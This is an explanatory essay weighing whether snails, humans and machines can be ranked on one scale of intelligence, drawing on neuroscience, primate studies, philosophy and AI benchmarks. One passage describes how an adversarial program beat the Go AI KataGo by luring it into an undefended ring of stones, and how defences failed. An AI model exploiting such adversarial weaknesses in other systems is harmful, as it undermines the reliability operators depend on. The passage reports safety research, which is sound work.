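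The same network can also make a snail spit something out. To tell which behavior they had triggered, the team recorded from a motor neuron that fires at a different phase in each. In all five nervous systems they tested, the new cell produced only the eating pattern, while a previously known cell produced only the spitting-out pattern. The new cell also responds to touch signals from the snail's rasping tongue, so it is part of a route from sensing food to swallowing it.

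### Four million to one

A human has roughly four million neurons for every neuron in a pond snail. *Neuropeptide Localization in Lymnaea stagnalis* gives about 20,000 for the snail and 86.06 billion for a human:

86,060,000,000 / 20,000 = 4,303,000.

*Transcriptome analysis provides genome annotation and expression profiles* reports that the snail has 20,000 to 25,000 neurons. With the higher figure, the ratio of human to snail neurons falls to about 3.4 million.

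Neither count is very secure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the human figure comes from the brains of four men, and calculates that such a small sample can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true average. The two ranges barely touch, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, has since defended the older figure, although his own group produced the lower one.

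The X-ray map showed 1,099 neurons in the snail's two feeding ganglia, more than three times an earlier estimate, and almost half of them were entirely below the surface. If counts for the other ganglia were too low by the same factor, which nobody has shown, the ratio of human to snail neurons would be a little over a million. With the published snail counts and Goriely's full range for humans, the ratio is between about 2.4 and 5 million.

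But the ratio doesn't measure how much more intelligent a human is than a snail. Neuron counts have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a human has four million times as many neurons. We could say the same of intelligence only if it rose in proportion to the number of neurons. Even then, Hawking's comparison would depend on whether we use differences or ratios. A machine with the equivalent of 172 billion neurons, or two human brains, would exceed us by about as many neurons as we exceed a snail. To exceed us by the same ratio, it would need about 370 quadrillion.

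There are also good reasons to doubt that intelligence is proportional to neuron count. The people in the two studies had no cognitive impairment, yet their counts ranged from 62 to 95 billion. The man with the highest count had about 50% more neurons than the woman with the lowest, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that he was 50% more intelligent. Totals also don't show where the neurons are. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, so a ratio of totals largely compares the wrong cells for judging intelligence.

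Neuron counts may still be related to intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a paper from one side of a dispute about fossil animals, reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains showed the expected effect, but laboratory mice did not, and even among primates the contribution of raw counts remains unclear. None of this evidence supports the inference that humans are four million times as intelligent as snails because they have four million times as many neurons.

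### What people have that snails lack

Some human abilities have no counterpart in a snail. A person can use language to talk about absent things in sentences nobody has said before. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, cite an estimate that people learn about 2,000 bits of information a day about word meanings from birth to adulthood. People can also state their assumptions, check whether a conclusion follows, and propose causes they cannot see, such as a germ or another person's motive. They can plan far ahead, as when a farmer saves seed for next spring.

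People also have a culture that accumulates. A pond snail hatches from an untended egg and learns on its own, while a child starts with numbers, tools and stories that earlier generations took thousands of years to develop. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) credits human brilliance to this sharing of information rather than to individual brainpower, and gives the example of people flying across the globe. No passenger could have built the plane alone. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich speaks of a shared "cultural brain".

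So it matters whether Hawking's "ours" means the intelligence of one human brain or of a whole civilisation. To separate the two, researchers can compare apes with children too young to have absorbed much culture. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans with 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on every kind of task. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from others, and gain their other advantages through it, the children should have been ahead only on social tasks.

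Each child and ape did the same set of 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as an experimenter moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution they had just watched, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right on the physical tasks, and the orangutans got about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and both kinds of ape got between 33% and 36%.

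The chimpanzees even beat the children at a few physical tasks, such as using the stick and adding quantities. The result fits the view that much of the gap between adult humans and apes comes from culture, which children are unusually good at absorbing. Herrmann and colleagues think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

The study doesn't show that a human brain without culture equals a chimpanzee's. The children were toddlers who had been using language for about a year, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children in tasks about reading another's behavior. The tests may also be too coarse to pick up some differences. Macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on them in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and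 Fischer, 2012). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on an adapted version.

Other experiments have found large differences in how fast individuals learn, even at tasks with no obvious link to culture. In one that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, an animal had to tip over the odd one out of three wooden objects to get food. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Words may have helped the children, but culture seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Individuals also have to learn fast enough to pick up culture in the first place, which snails can't do.

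### Degree or kind

In 1871 Charles Darwin described the difference between human and animal minds as "one of degree and not of kind". But he also called the difference "enormous", even between an ape and a person with few abstract words, in a passage quoted in *why are we so odd?!* (Penn, 2011). Hawking's premise that there is no qualitative difference between the brains of earthworms and humans is a version of the same idea.

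Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make the best-known attack on Darwin's view in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that human bodies and brains evolved by small steps, but argue that human and animal minds now work in importantly different ways. Animals and humans both learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. They claim that only humans can compare the relations themselves when the things involved look nothing alike. For example, even young children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

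The claim may seem to conflict with experiments in which animals recognise sameness. Researchers show an animal a pair such as AA and reward it for choosing BB rather than CD. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH rather than JJ. The right answer shares no items with the sample, so an animal that succeeds appears to understand the relations "same" and "different". Some apes pass this test, and baboons and pigeons pass versions with more items in each display. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by choosing the display whose items are as varied as the sample's.

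Shannon entropy is one measure of variety. For n different and equally common items, it is log₂ n bits. A display of 16 different icons therefore has 4 bits of entropy, a display of two different icons has 1 bit, and a display of identical icons has 0 bits, however many there are. An animal that relies on variety should therefore start to make mistakes on "different" trials when the display shrinks, but not on "same" trials.

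Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in a 2001 experiment that Penn and colleagues describe. They trained two baboons and two people on arrays of 16 icons, then cut the sample array to two icons. The baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials, while the people's performance did not change significantly. The experiment tested only two baboons, but other researchers have also found that pigeons and baboons do much better with 16 items than with two. So the animals seem to have passed the test in a different way from humans.

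Penn and colleagues have not shown that the difference is permanent or that it has a single cause. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), Wasserman suggests that animals might show more relational thought if they had the experiences that lead to it in children. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), Thomas Suddendorf says that the gap looks sharp because all our close hominid relatives are extinct. If they had survived, we might see a series of intermediate minds. He also thinks it is too early to conclude that one trait explains the difference.

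Cantlon and Piantadosi defend continuity but agree that humans can do things other animals cannot do at all. They attribute this to information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention. In their view, human evolution increased this capacity, and new abilities followed.

A small increase in memory could give a learner a new ability. For example, a learner who can hold only three items at a time never sees that AB repeats in the sequence ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that could produce a sequence. Very short sequences generally have no program shorter than themselves, so even a perfect learner can only memorise them. Once the model could hold more than four or five items, it began to find rules that it could extend to longer sequences.

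They also point to a result from the theory of computation. If a computer has less than about log(log n) units of memory for an input of length n, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, called regular languages. It can check that a string alternates between a and b, but not that a run of a's is followed by exactly as many b's, because that requires keeping a count that could grow without limit. The theorem proves that more of one resource can be enough for a new kind of ability, though strictly speaking it doesn't separate humans from snails, since every real brain has limited memory.

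The evidence from animals is less clear. A nine-month study compared a bonobo with a child who had had similar experience with language. The child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could follow spoken sentences much longer than those he produced, but had trouble when he had to keep several things in mind, as in "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". We would expect this if his difficulty was capacity rather than grammar.

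On the other hand, chimpanzees that had practised for a year could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people could. If four or five items are enough to discover rules, it is unclear why these chimpanzees don't have more of the abilities that depend on rules. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that chimpanzees usually do much worse than people at memory tasks. In a card-matching game, for example, chimpanzees keep track of fewer than four cards, while people keep track of 12. But the reply would be stronger if researchers could measure capacity directly, which Cantlon and Piantadosi admit is difficult.

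The main disagreement is over whether more capacity would be enough. If we could give an ape's brain a human's capacity and change nothing else, Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect it to learn analogies and complex grammar. Penn and colleagues would expect it to gain only an excellent memory, because they think it would still lack the means to represent the relations these skills depend on. Nobody can run that experiment. The machines I. J. Good and Hawking imagined would raise much the same question about minds above ours, since a machine could have a larger memory than we do with or without new ways of representing things.

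### The ladder of species

The snail is far below the ape on the traditional ladder of nature, which runs from simple animals up to humans and goes back to Aristotle. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized psychologists who still relied on such a ladder. Dewey (2007), in an online textbook, explains their argument that living species are not one another's ancestors. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees, so we shouldn't expect a slightly smarter rat to think like a cat.

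The last common ancestor of snails and humans lived more than 500 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving ever since, so we cannot assume that a snail's abilities are the ones humans started with.

This criticism rules out reading "snail, human, machine" as three stages on one path, with the machine as the natural next step. But we can still compare two animals' abilities without assuming that one is descended from the other, just as we can compare how fast a horse and an ostrich run. In a reply to Campbell and Hodos, the psychologist Gary Greenberg defends a modified ladder of levels of organisation, on which a snail could belong to a lower level than a human without being our ancestor. Cantlon and Piantadosi are more cautious. They rank species by how they do on particular tasks, but say that animals are too specialised for one definition of intelligence to cover them all.

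In the 1980s, the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that no experiment had shown any difference in intelligence, of degree or of kind, among vertebrates other than humans. When a fish fails a task that a rat passes, it may be because the fish sees the signals badly, doesn't care about the reward or can't easily make the required movement. Until researchers rule out explanations like these, he thought, they should assume that fish and rats are equally intelligent. He made an exception for humans because of language.

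Later comparisons make it hard to accept Macphail's view, which implies that a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. In the odd-one-out experiment, cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials, more than twice as many as chimpanzees needed to master it. In a comparison of 79 primate species, apes learned a general strategy when experimenters kept reversing which object had the food, while lemurs and their relatives learned each reversal from scratch. Macphail could still say that raccoons found the objects uninteresting, but he would need a similar explanation for every task, and some of these would have to account for differences between closely related species.

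His claim doesn't cover snails, which are not vertebrates. But he, like Penn and colleagues, puts the most important boundary between humans and all other animals. If they are right, much of what impresses us about the gap between a human and a snail also separates a human from a chimpanzee, so Hawking could have used a chimpanzee in his comparison.

### One distance or many

On some tasks, researchers could measure how much humans and snails differ. Both can learn that one event predicts another, for example, so researchers could compare how many repetitions each needs and how long each remembers. But humans also have abilities that snails lack altogether, such as understanding a contract. Researchers can't measure how far a snail is from having that ability, just as they can't calculate a chess rating for a creature that loses every game.

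The abilities also work together, which we would miss if we listed them separately and added them up. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, notes that even if every human mental trait exists in some other species, humans may be the only species with all of them. Planning is more powerful in someone who can also talk, because other people can help with the plan and continue it after the planner dies.

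Cantlon and Piantadosi offer the best hope of combining these differences into one distance. If information capacity explains both the measurable differences and the added abilities, we could compare a snail, a human and a machine in bits per second, a scale with a true zero. But on their account, equal increases in capacity don't always add equal abilities. Going from three items of memory to five may make rules and grammar possible, while the same increase elsewhere on the scale may only make existing skills faster. So even if we knew that a machine had ten times our capacity, or a million times, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it differed from us more than we differ from snails.

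We could instead measure each gap by the number of abilities that one side has and the other lacks, but there is no agreed way to count abilities. Language could be one ability or dozens, depending on whether we count grammar, vocabulary and storytelling separately. We also don't know whether humans lack any abilities in the way that snails lack language. According to the universality thesis, humans could in principle understand anything. If that is true, a machine could still be faster, more accurate and better informed than any human, but the comparison with snails would be less striking, because snails can't understand language even in principle, while we could understand anything the machine does.

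## Philosophical objections to ranking minds on a single scale

Hawking's comparison places snails, humans and machines on one scale of intelligence, but some philosophers and computer scientists think no such scale exists. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticize what they call the linear model, the view that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. They point out that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence also rely on this model, because such forecasts need a single quantity to measure.

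### Too many ways to add up abilities

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by success at achieving goals in environments. From there they argue roughly as follows:

1. A mind can be good at achieving some goals in some environments and bad at others.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to list them or to decide how much each one counts.
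3. Any overall score for intelligence depends on the list and the weights.
4. So no overall score is uniquely correct, and neither is a ranking that relies on one.

To give intelligence a single score, we would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure performance and combine the results. We might also add a penalty so that a system that is very bad at something important scores low overall, however well it does elsewhere. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

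The ranking can depend on the rule for combining scores as well as on the weights. Suppose a program scores 1.0 at one task and 0.1 at another, and a person scores 0.5 at both. If we take the ordinary average, the program wins by 0.55 to 0.5. If we multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives low scores more influence, the person wins by 0.5 to about 0.32. Legg and Hutter's formula uses an average that gives more weight to simple environments, and its ranking can change with the choice of reference machine.

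Choosing which tasks to include is difficult even before anyone assigns weights to them. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no clear reason to think that this ability and the ability to solve verbal puzzles are parts of one thing. But if we leave vision out, we ignore a large part of what most people's minds do.

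The weights would hardly matter if abilities rose and fell together, as they tend to do among people, but that pattern may not hold for other species or for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but that this doesn't show they match people in general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion rules out a uniquely correct score, but different scoring methods can still rank particular pairs the same way. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If almost any plausible metric also puts people above snails, that ranking isn't arbitrary, even though any number attached to it would be arbitrary.

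### The human level

Hawking measures the distance to both machines and snails from "ours", the human level of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the human level can't mark a point on an objective scale because it moves whenever machines reach it, has no clear boundary and reflects the talents of one species.

People regarded mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it, and then decided that playing chess well wasn't enough to show intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore.

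The boundary is unclear enough that people disagree about whether machines have already crossed it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that by reasonable standards current systems already have general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used a stricter standard. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said that a system with general intelligence should be fairly consistent, while the models of the time were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others.

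Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Their plans would fail almost anywhere in the universe, from the deep sea to the center of a star. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, aren't the standard.

A vague standard for ranking minds is not much of a problem for Hawking, because the minds he compares are supposed to differ greatly in intelligence. People can disagree about when dusk turns into night and still agree that midnight is darker than noon.

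The bias towards human talents is more serious, because it affects the sizes of the gaps. Suppose we choose 100 things people do, and a human succeeds at 95 of them and a snail at 1. The human leads the snail by 94 tasks, but no machine can lead the human by more than 5, so Hawking's comparison is false of every possible machine. If we then add 200 tasks that neither people nor snails can do but some machine might, the abilities of the human and the snail haven't changed and the human still leads by 94, but a machine could now lead the human by as many as 205.

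### The center fielder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the boldest version of the objection in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he names Hawking among the people who take a machine takeover seriously. His argument is short:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale.
2. To call one mind smarter than another, we would need a single scale.
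3. So "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly challenges believers in a single scale to rank eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, although it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, just as they learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. He says such minds would be different from us rather than smarter, although we might want to call them smarter.

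The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten left open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but he denied that having many would make comparison meaningless. His example was center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, among other skills. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is a better center fielder than he is, however the skills are weighted. He wrote that a superintelligence wouldn't have to resemble us or be unlimited, because "it only needs to outperform us".

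Felten is describing dominance, and his example shows that "better" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. A reader objected in the comments that we understand the component skills of a center fielder better than those of intelligence. The objection is fair, so anyone who claims that one mind dominates another has to supply a list of tasks.

Kelly also doubts that any machine will ever achieve dominance over people. He expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but thinks that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a device that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. He adds that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, even after 200 years of industry.

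But this trade-off is between general and specialised machines, not between machines and people. A general machine could lose to the best chess program at chess and still beat every human at chess and everything else. Humans are generalists too, and a machine can use far more energy and memory than a brain. It can also call on specialised machines. One commenter on the forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* observes that ChatGPT couldn't reliably predict a program's output, but could give the right answer once it was set up to run the program.

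### Four minds and four tasks

Here are invented scores for a snail, a human, a chess program and a hypothetical machine. Higher scores are better, and for now only their order within each column is meaningful.

| | Learning that one event predicts another | Chess | Explaining a plan | Designing an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Chess program | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
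| Machine | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The human dominates the snail, beating it at every task, and the machine dominates the human in the same way. We can therefore rank the three without choosing weights. Whatever positive weights someone picks, the human's weighted average will be higher than the snail's, because every task adds to the human's lead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about arbitrary weights doesn't apply to these pairs.

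The chess program has no place in this ranking. It beats the snail at chess, but the snail beats it at simple learning, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of the chess program and the human. It is even true of the chess program and the machine, because the machine is slightly weaker at chess, as we would expect from Kelly's trade-off. Dominance therefore ranks only three of the six pairs in the table.

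Dominance also depends on which tasks we list. Suppose we add the task of following another snail's slime trail, at which the snail scores 9 and the human 0. The human no longer dominates the snail. We could drop the task because nobody cares about it, or we could return to weights and work out which ones would put the snail on top. The human leads by 5, 6, 8 and 6 points on the original tasks and trails by 9 on the new one. If the original tasks share the remaining weight equally, and a point is worth the same everywhere, the snail comes out ahead only when slime trails get more than about 41% of the total weight. Hardly anyone would defend that, so the human still ranks above the snail, but the ranking now depends on the weights.

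We can't tell from dominance alone which gap is larger. The human leads the snail by 5, 6, 8 and 6 points, and the machine leads the human by 2, 3, 1 and 3, so the lower gap looks larger at every task. But if only the order within each column means anything, we can change each of the machine's 9s to 20 and the chess program's 10 to 21 without changing who beats whom at any task. The machine now leads the human by 13, 14, 12 and 14, so the upper gap looks larger at every task. To compare the gaps, we need to know what a point is worth, as we do with chess ratings.

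If we compared the gaps by counting how many minds fit into each, with every mind dominating the one before, the result would depend on which minds happen to exist. A mouse and a monkey might fit between the snail and the human. A company could fit twenty models between the human and the machine by releasing a small improvement every month.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a looser version of Felten's reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a scalar, a quantity that a single number can express, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that humans far outdo chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, so machines could far outdo humans too.

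This works as an argument that such a gap is possible, but humans don't outperform chimpanzees at every mental task. Practised chimpanzees rival people at remembering flashed numerals, and a commenter on the forum post about intelligence graphs bets that a chimpanzee would choose a better route through the trees than a human athlete. When Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap clear, they give most of the weight to abilities like those that, as they say, put us on the Moon. That weighting is sensible for people who worry about who will control the future, but other weightings could give a gap of a different size.

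### Davis against Bostrom

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that Bostrom's forecast of a quick step from human to superhuman machines depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. We can measure processing speed, memory and brain size, but we don't know how they relate to intelligence across species, because "we have no useful measure or even definition of intelligence across animals". Davis concludes that the case for a quick step becomes much weaker if we stop treating intelligence as a single quantity.

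Davis also doubts that the quantities we can measure would give a machine the advantages Bostrom expects. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can still do everything B can do, but it takes ten times as long. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and us to the gap between us and a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't have the power over mice that we do.

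The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, replied in February 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offers his equations as illustrations and says that one could replace the single number with a profile of many abilities.

MIRI adds that a vague quantity can still support a useful prediction. In its example, a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago sees that writing lets people store and share ideas, and predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. He would have been broadly right, even though "knowledge level" isn't a single quantity and he couldn't have predicted any particular discovery. The example works well for Bostrom, who predicts a direction of change, but less well for Hawking's comparison, because a merchant who predicted that knowledge would grow more in the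 next 5,000 years than in the previous 5,000 would have needed some way to measure it.

MIRI imagines scientists whose only advantage is thinking a million times faster than we do. They could make about 115 years of progress in an hour, though MIRI grants that they would have to slow down if a discovery first required building a huge particle accelerator. Davis is right about speed only if the tasks have no deadlines, because the fast machine would dominate the slow one on a list of tasks with deadlines.

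Davis also accepts a claim that is hard to reconcile with his objection that we cannot measure distances between species. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, says that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse, and Davis calls this "true and important". Ranking the three minds shows that the gap between the mouse and Einstein is larger than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, since the first contains the second, but it can't show that the second is tiny by comparison.

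### Dropping the word "intelligence"

MIRI finds Chalmers's version of the argument, which uses a self-amplifying capacity G and a capacity H that people care about, more plausible than Bostrom's. In the formal version, each generation of machines can build a successor with at least δ times its own G, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If G grows by 10% per generation, it passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations, and if it doubles each time, it does so after seven.

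Chalmers assumes only that for any level of H we choose, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it, so H need not grow at the same rate as G. It is enough for G and H to rise together in one type of machine, rather than in all minds. A machine with high G also doesn't need high H itself, as long as it can build others that have it. For example, Chalmers doubts that skill at design goes with happiness, but finds it somewhat more plausible that such skill goes with the ability to create happy systems.

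This avoids most of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, because nobody has to weigh vision against chess. But the problem of scale remains, because "10% better" and "100 times" are ratios, while Chalmers's definition of a measure requires only that it put systems in the right order, though he says one might ask for more. Suppose four generations of machines have G scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Converting each score to G/(1 + G) keeps the order but changes the scores to 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, which can never reach 1. Growth that is explosive on the first scale therefore levels off on the second, although the machines are the same.

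We could avoid this by choosing capacities with natural units, such as the hours a machine takes to write a certain program. Then "twice as fast" has a definite meaning, and the argument could show that machines will far surpass us at programming. It still wouldn't establish Hawking's comparison, because a snail can't write the program at all.

### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, attacks the idea of general intelligence from another side. He did so on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, in *EP20* (2025), released on 15 December as he was leaving Meta after twelve years. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He and three co-authors developed the argument two months later: Goldfeder,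 Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue along these lines:

1. Evolution made humans good at the kinds of task that mattered for survival, and they adapt well within that range.
2. Outside it, they do badly or cannot do the task at all.
3. A mind with those limits isn't general.
4. So human intelligence isn't general, and human-level AI wouldn't be either.

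Chess is their main example. LeCun says that people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. They think we miss our limits because we cannot see our own blind spots. LeCun made this point earlier in a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, saying that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine.

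Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented chess, and 747s too, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

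Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they are confusing the two kinds of intelligence. They think humans have neither, because with finite time, memory and attention we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A simple count supports this. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible rules that give a yes or no answer for every combination. With 30 facts, just writing down one arbitrary rule takes about a billion bits, and nobody could learn it.

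But almost none of these rules has a pattern that would let a learner do better than memorising the answers, and almost none would be useful. Every finite machine also fails at nearly all of them as the number of facts grows, so this kind of narrowness doesn't separate humans from machines. The chess example is also weaker evidence than LeCun suggests. The best programs lead Carlsen by about as many rating points as he leads a strong club player, and few people would say the club player can't play chess.

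LeCun's position does little to weaken Hawking's comparison. If human talents are only a small part of what minds could do, machines have more room to exceed us. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do, and can also fill gaps in our skills. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Time is a ratio scale, so we could say that one system learns a task twice as fast as another. But one system might learn languages faster while the other learns games faster, so to rank them overall we would still have to decide how much each task counts.

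### Strange intelligence and the evidence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that AI will be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Even in areas where it excels, it will sometimes make errors that few humans would make. An intelligence is familiar, by contrast, to the degree that it thinks like us. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant systems", machines that exceed us at some things and have serious deficits at others.

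In an early example, researchers found they could make a reliable image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs had understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments suggested that the programs were responding consistently to features people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

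The board game Go is a harder test, because the best programs are far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing well. It drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

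Amateurs easily beat the attacking program at ordinary Go, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can fit those results, so the linear model can fail even for a single game with clear winners.

The weakness was also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried to fix it by training on hand-built positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

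Other odd failures have disappeared much faster. In the forum post about intelligence graphs, the poster complains that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter then tried the task on OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another explained that language models process text in chunks called tokens, not words, so the task is a bit like asking a person to talk until they have said 269 words beginning with T. A third quoted Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that catching a machine in a mistake is only a "petty triumph" over that one machine.

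One commenter expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If that happens, a single scale would describe the long-term change quite well but the years in between badly.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 support both sides. This benchmark puts players in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best leading model scored about half a percent, although models could already do advanced mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%.

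In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gave Astra two scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the second one used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works with. Astra had almost mastered the hardest problems in FrontierMath, but with the standard harness it was still well short of a perfect score on games that people can solve. This is the sort of profile Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict. With the second harness, however, Astra had almost no weakness on this test.

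The answer depends on whether the harness is part of the mind we are measuring. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, which makes sense because every model then gets the same help. It is less obviously the right basis for comparing a model with a person, since we don't usually think less of people for relying on tools, as mathematicians do when they work on paper.

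The evidence fits the claim that AI has an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Because several human advantages have shrunk quickly, it gives less support to another of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectations, that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. Still, researchers found KataGo's weakness only because they looked for it, and other machines may have undiscovered weaknesses. This makes it very hard to establish that a machine dominates us, even on an agreed list of tasks. But humans don't strictly dominate snails either, since snails can make slime trails and we can't, and we still rank ourselves above them. A machine with a few strange weaknesses could rank above us on the same grounds.

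## What correlations between test scores show about general intelligence

The choice of weights matters less when abilities are positively correlated. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have since reported similar patterns in some animals and in AI models. These patterns are a good reason to rank people against people, or models against models, but a much weaker reason to rank a snail, a person and a machine against one another.

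### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose four people take three tests and get these marks:

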